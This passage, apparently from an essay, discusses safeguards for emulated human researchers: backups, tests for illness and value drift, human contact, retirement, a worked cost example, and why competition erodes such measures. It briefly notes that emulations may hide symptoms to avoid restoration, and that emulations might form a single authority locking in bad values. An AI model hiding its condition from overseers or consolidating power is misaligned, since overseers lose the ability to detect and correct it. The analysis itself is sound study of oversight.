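Restoring an emulation to an earlier state erases any illness it has developed since then, along with what it has learned from human society. Someone can brief a restored guard on the public's new concerns, but it won't remember the friendships that made those concerns matter to it.

If each emulation runs only briefly, there is little experience on which to judge its character. Running a thousand copies for a month each provides excellent evidence about the first month but none about the tenth year, so nobody would know what to expect if an emergency forced the project to keep one running for ten years.

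Restoring an emulation after every alarm also encourages it to hide its symptoms. Operators could encourage honesty by offering treatment first and restoring the emulation only if treatment fails. A guaranteed retirement also helps, because the emulation does not lose everything by admitting that it is no longer fit to work.

Other safeguards make detection easier. Backups provide the earlier selves and copies used in testing. A realistic simulated body can show early signs of illness, such as poor sleep or high stress hormones. Human friends may notice that an emulation has become bitter before any test detects it, and colleagues from different templates are more likely than its own copies to find its new ideas strange.

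### A worked example

Suppose eight researchers from eight templates work together for ten subjective years at a speed factor of 100. The settings below are illustrative, because nobody knows enough to recommend particular values.

| Safeguard | Illustrative setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Generic skeleton, hormones matched to each template, eight hours of sleep | A third of each subjective day |
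| Surroundings | Shared virtual campus with private rooms; operators adjust light and noise but not news | Little computation |
| Selection | Sixteen finalists, with five trial copies of each run for one year | 80 subjective years of computing |
| Backups | Daily for the last month, monthly for the whole term | About 1,200 saved states |
| Contact | 100 minutes a week with humans at human speed; one emulated visitor for a week each month | 36 calendar days; about 2 subjective years of computing |
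| Detection | Tests on copies every three months; three copies of the first backup spend a week judging each researcher every year | About 5 subjective years of computing |
| Cap | Ten years of work, then 40 years at human speed | 320 subjective years of computing |

Without human contact, the project would take 36.5 calendar days. The weekly conversations would cut the overall speed factor to about 50 and extend the project to 73 days. The humans would have to work in shifts, because a subjective week passes every three hours and 20 minutes and half of that time is conversation. Private conversations with all eight researchers would occupy about 17 people full time.

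The work needs 80 subjective years of computing, and the safeguards, mostly retirement, bring the total to nearly 490. Giving all 80 trial copies the same retirement would take another 3,200 subjective years, so this project would have to store most of them until somebody could pay for it. A project this small might do better to skip the trials and rely on ordinary tests.

There would be 320 tests over the ten years. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, healthy researchers would fail about 16 times, and restoring them each time to a state three months old would erase a total of four researcher-years of work. Requiring a second, independent test to agree would reduce the expected number of false alarms to less than one. But if each test caught 80% of real cases, the two together would catch only 64%.

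Suppose one researcher, a chemist, becomes paranoid in the sixth year, and the operators notice six subjective months later. Restoring the chemist to its state before the paranoia erases those six months of work, 26 conversations with humans and six visits. For the chemist's human friends, all of this happened within the last four days.

If the chemist recovered at human speed, its colleagues would live through four years in one calendar month. Treatment by an emulated therapist at the team's own speed would be much less disruptive. If treatment failed, the operators could restore the chemist and ask the visitors to help it catch up.

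### Why competition makes safeguards hard to keep

A rival team without weekly conversations would finish in half the time, and one that also deleted its workers at the end would need far less computing. Shulman argues that competitive pressure like this could become overwhelming. If emulations are cheap to copy, companies will keep making them until wages barely cover the cost of hardware. Even a modest gain in productivity then lets one group of copies outbid the others for computers, so companies that refuse risky changes to their emulations' minds could go out of business.

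A country could ban such changes, but Shulman expects it to fall behind countries that don't. He considers an economy that doubles every few weeks. If two economies started out equal, and one doubled every four weeks while safeguards slowed the other's growth by a tenth, the first would be about two and a half times as large as the second after a year.

Companies would probably keep backups and good selection anyway, because an emulation with psychosis does poor work. They would have less reason to prevent value drift, since an emulated researcher can stop caring about the public and still be brilliant. Competition would therefore threaten human contact and retirement first. Linssen and Koene also worry that cheap emulations with less accurate brain models might be prone to mental disorders or even develop new ones.

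Hanson is less worried about extreme changes, because he thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to redesign much. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argues that contracts and property rights can achieve most of the cooperation emulations need. But a contract mainly protects the people who sign it. A laboratory and its customer might both gain by ending an emulation's contact with human society, while the public bears the risk.

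Any agreement to keep the safeguards would therefore need inspectors to check how many emulations each company runs, how fast they run, and whether the software and backups are the ones it declared. Hanson thinks regulating copying worldwide would require strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage. One commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* fears that people will run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them undetected.

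Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that open research would make emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Without that security, inspectors would have to look for stolen copies as well as registered ones.

An inspector could confirm from ordinary financial records that a company had paid for retirement in advance. Weekly contact is harder to verify because somebody has to watch it happen. An inspector who visited every three months could miss the eight researchers' 73-day project entirely. Shulman's joint teams of emulated inspectors could keep up if they ran at the same speed as the workers.

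Shulman thinks emulations might try to end the competition by forming a single authority that could enforce such rules everywhere. That would remove the pressure to take risks with their minds, but it could also lock in bad values.
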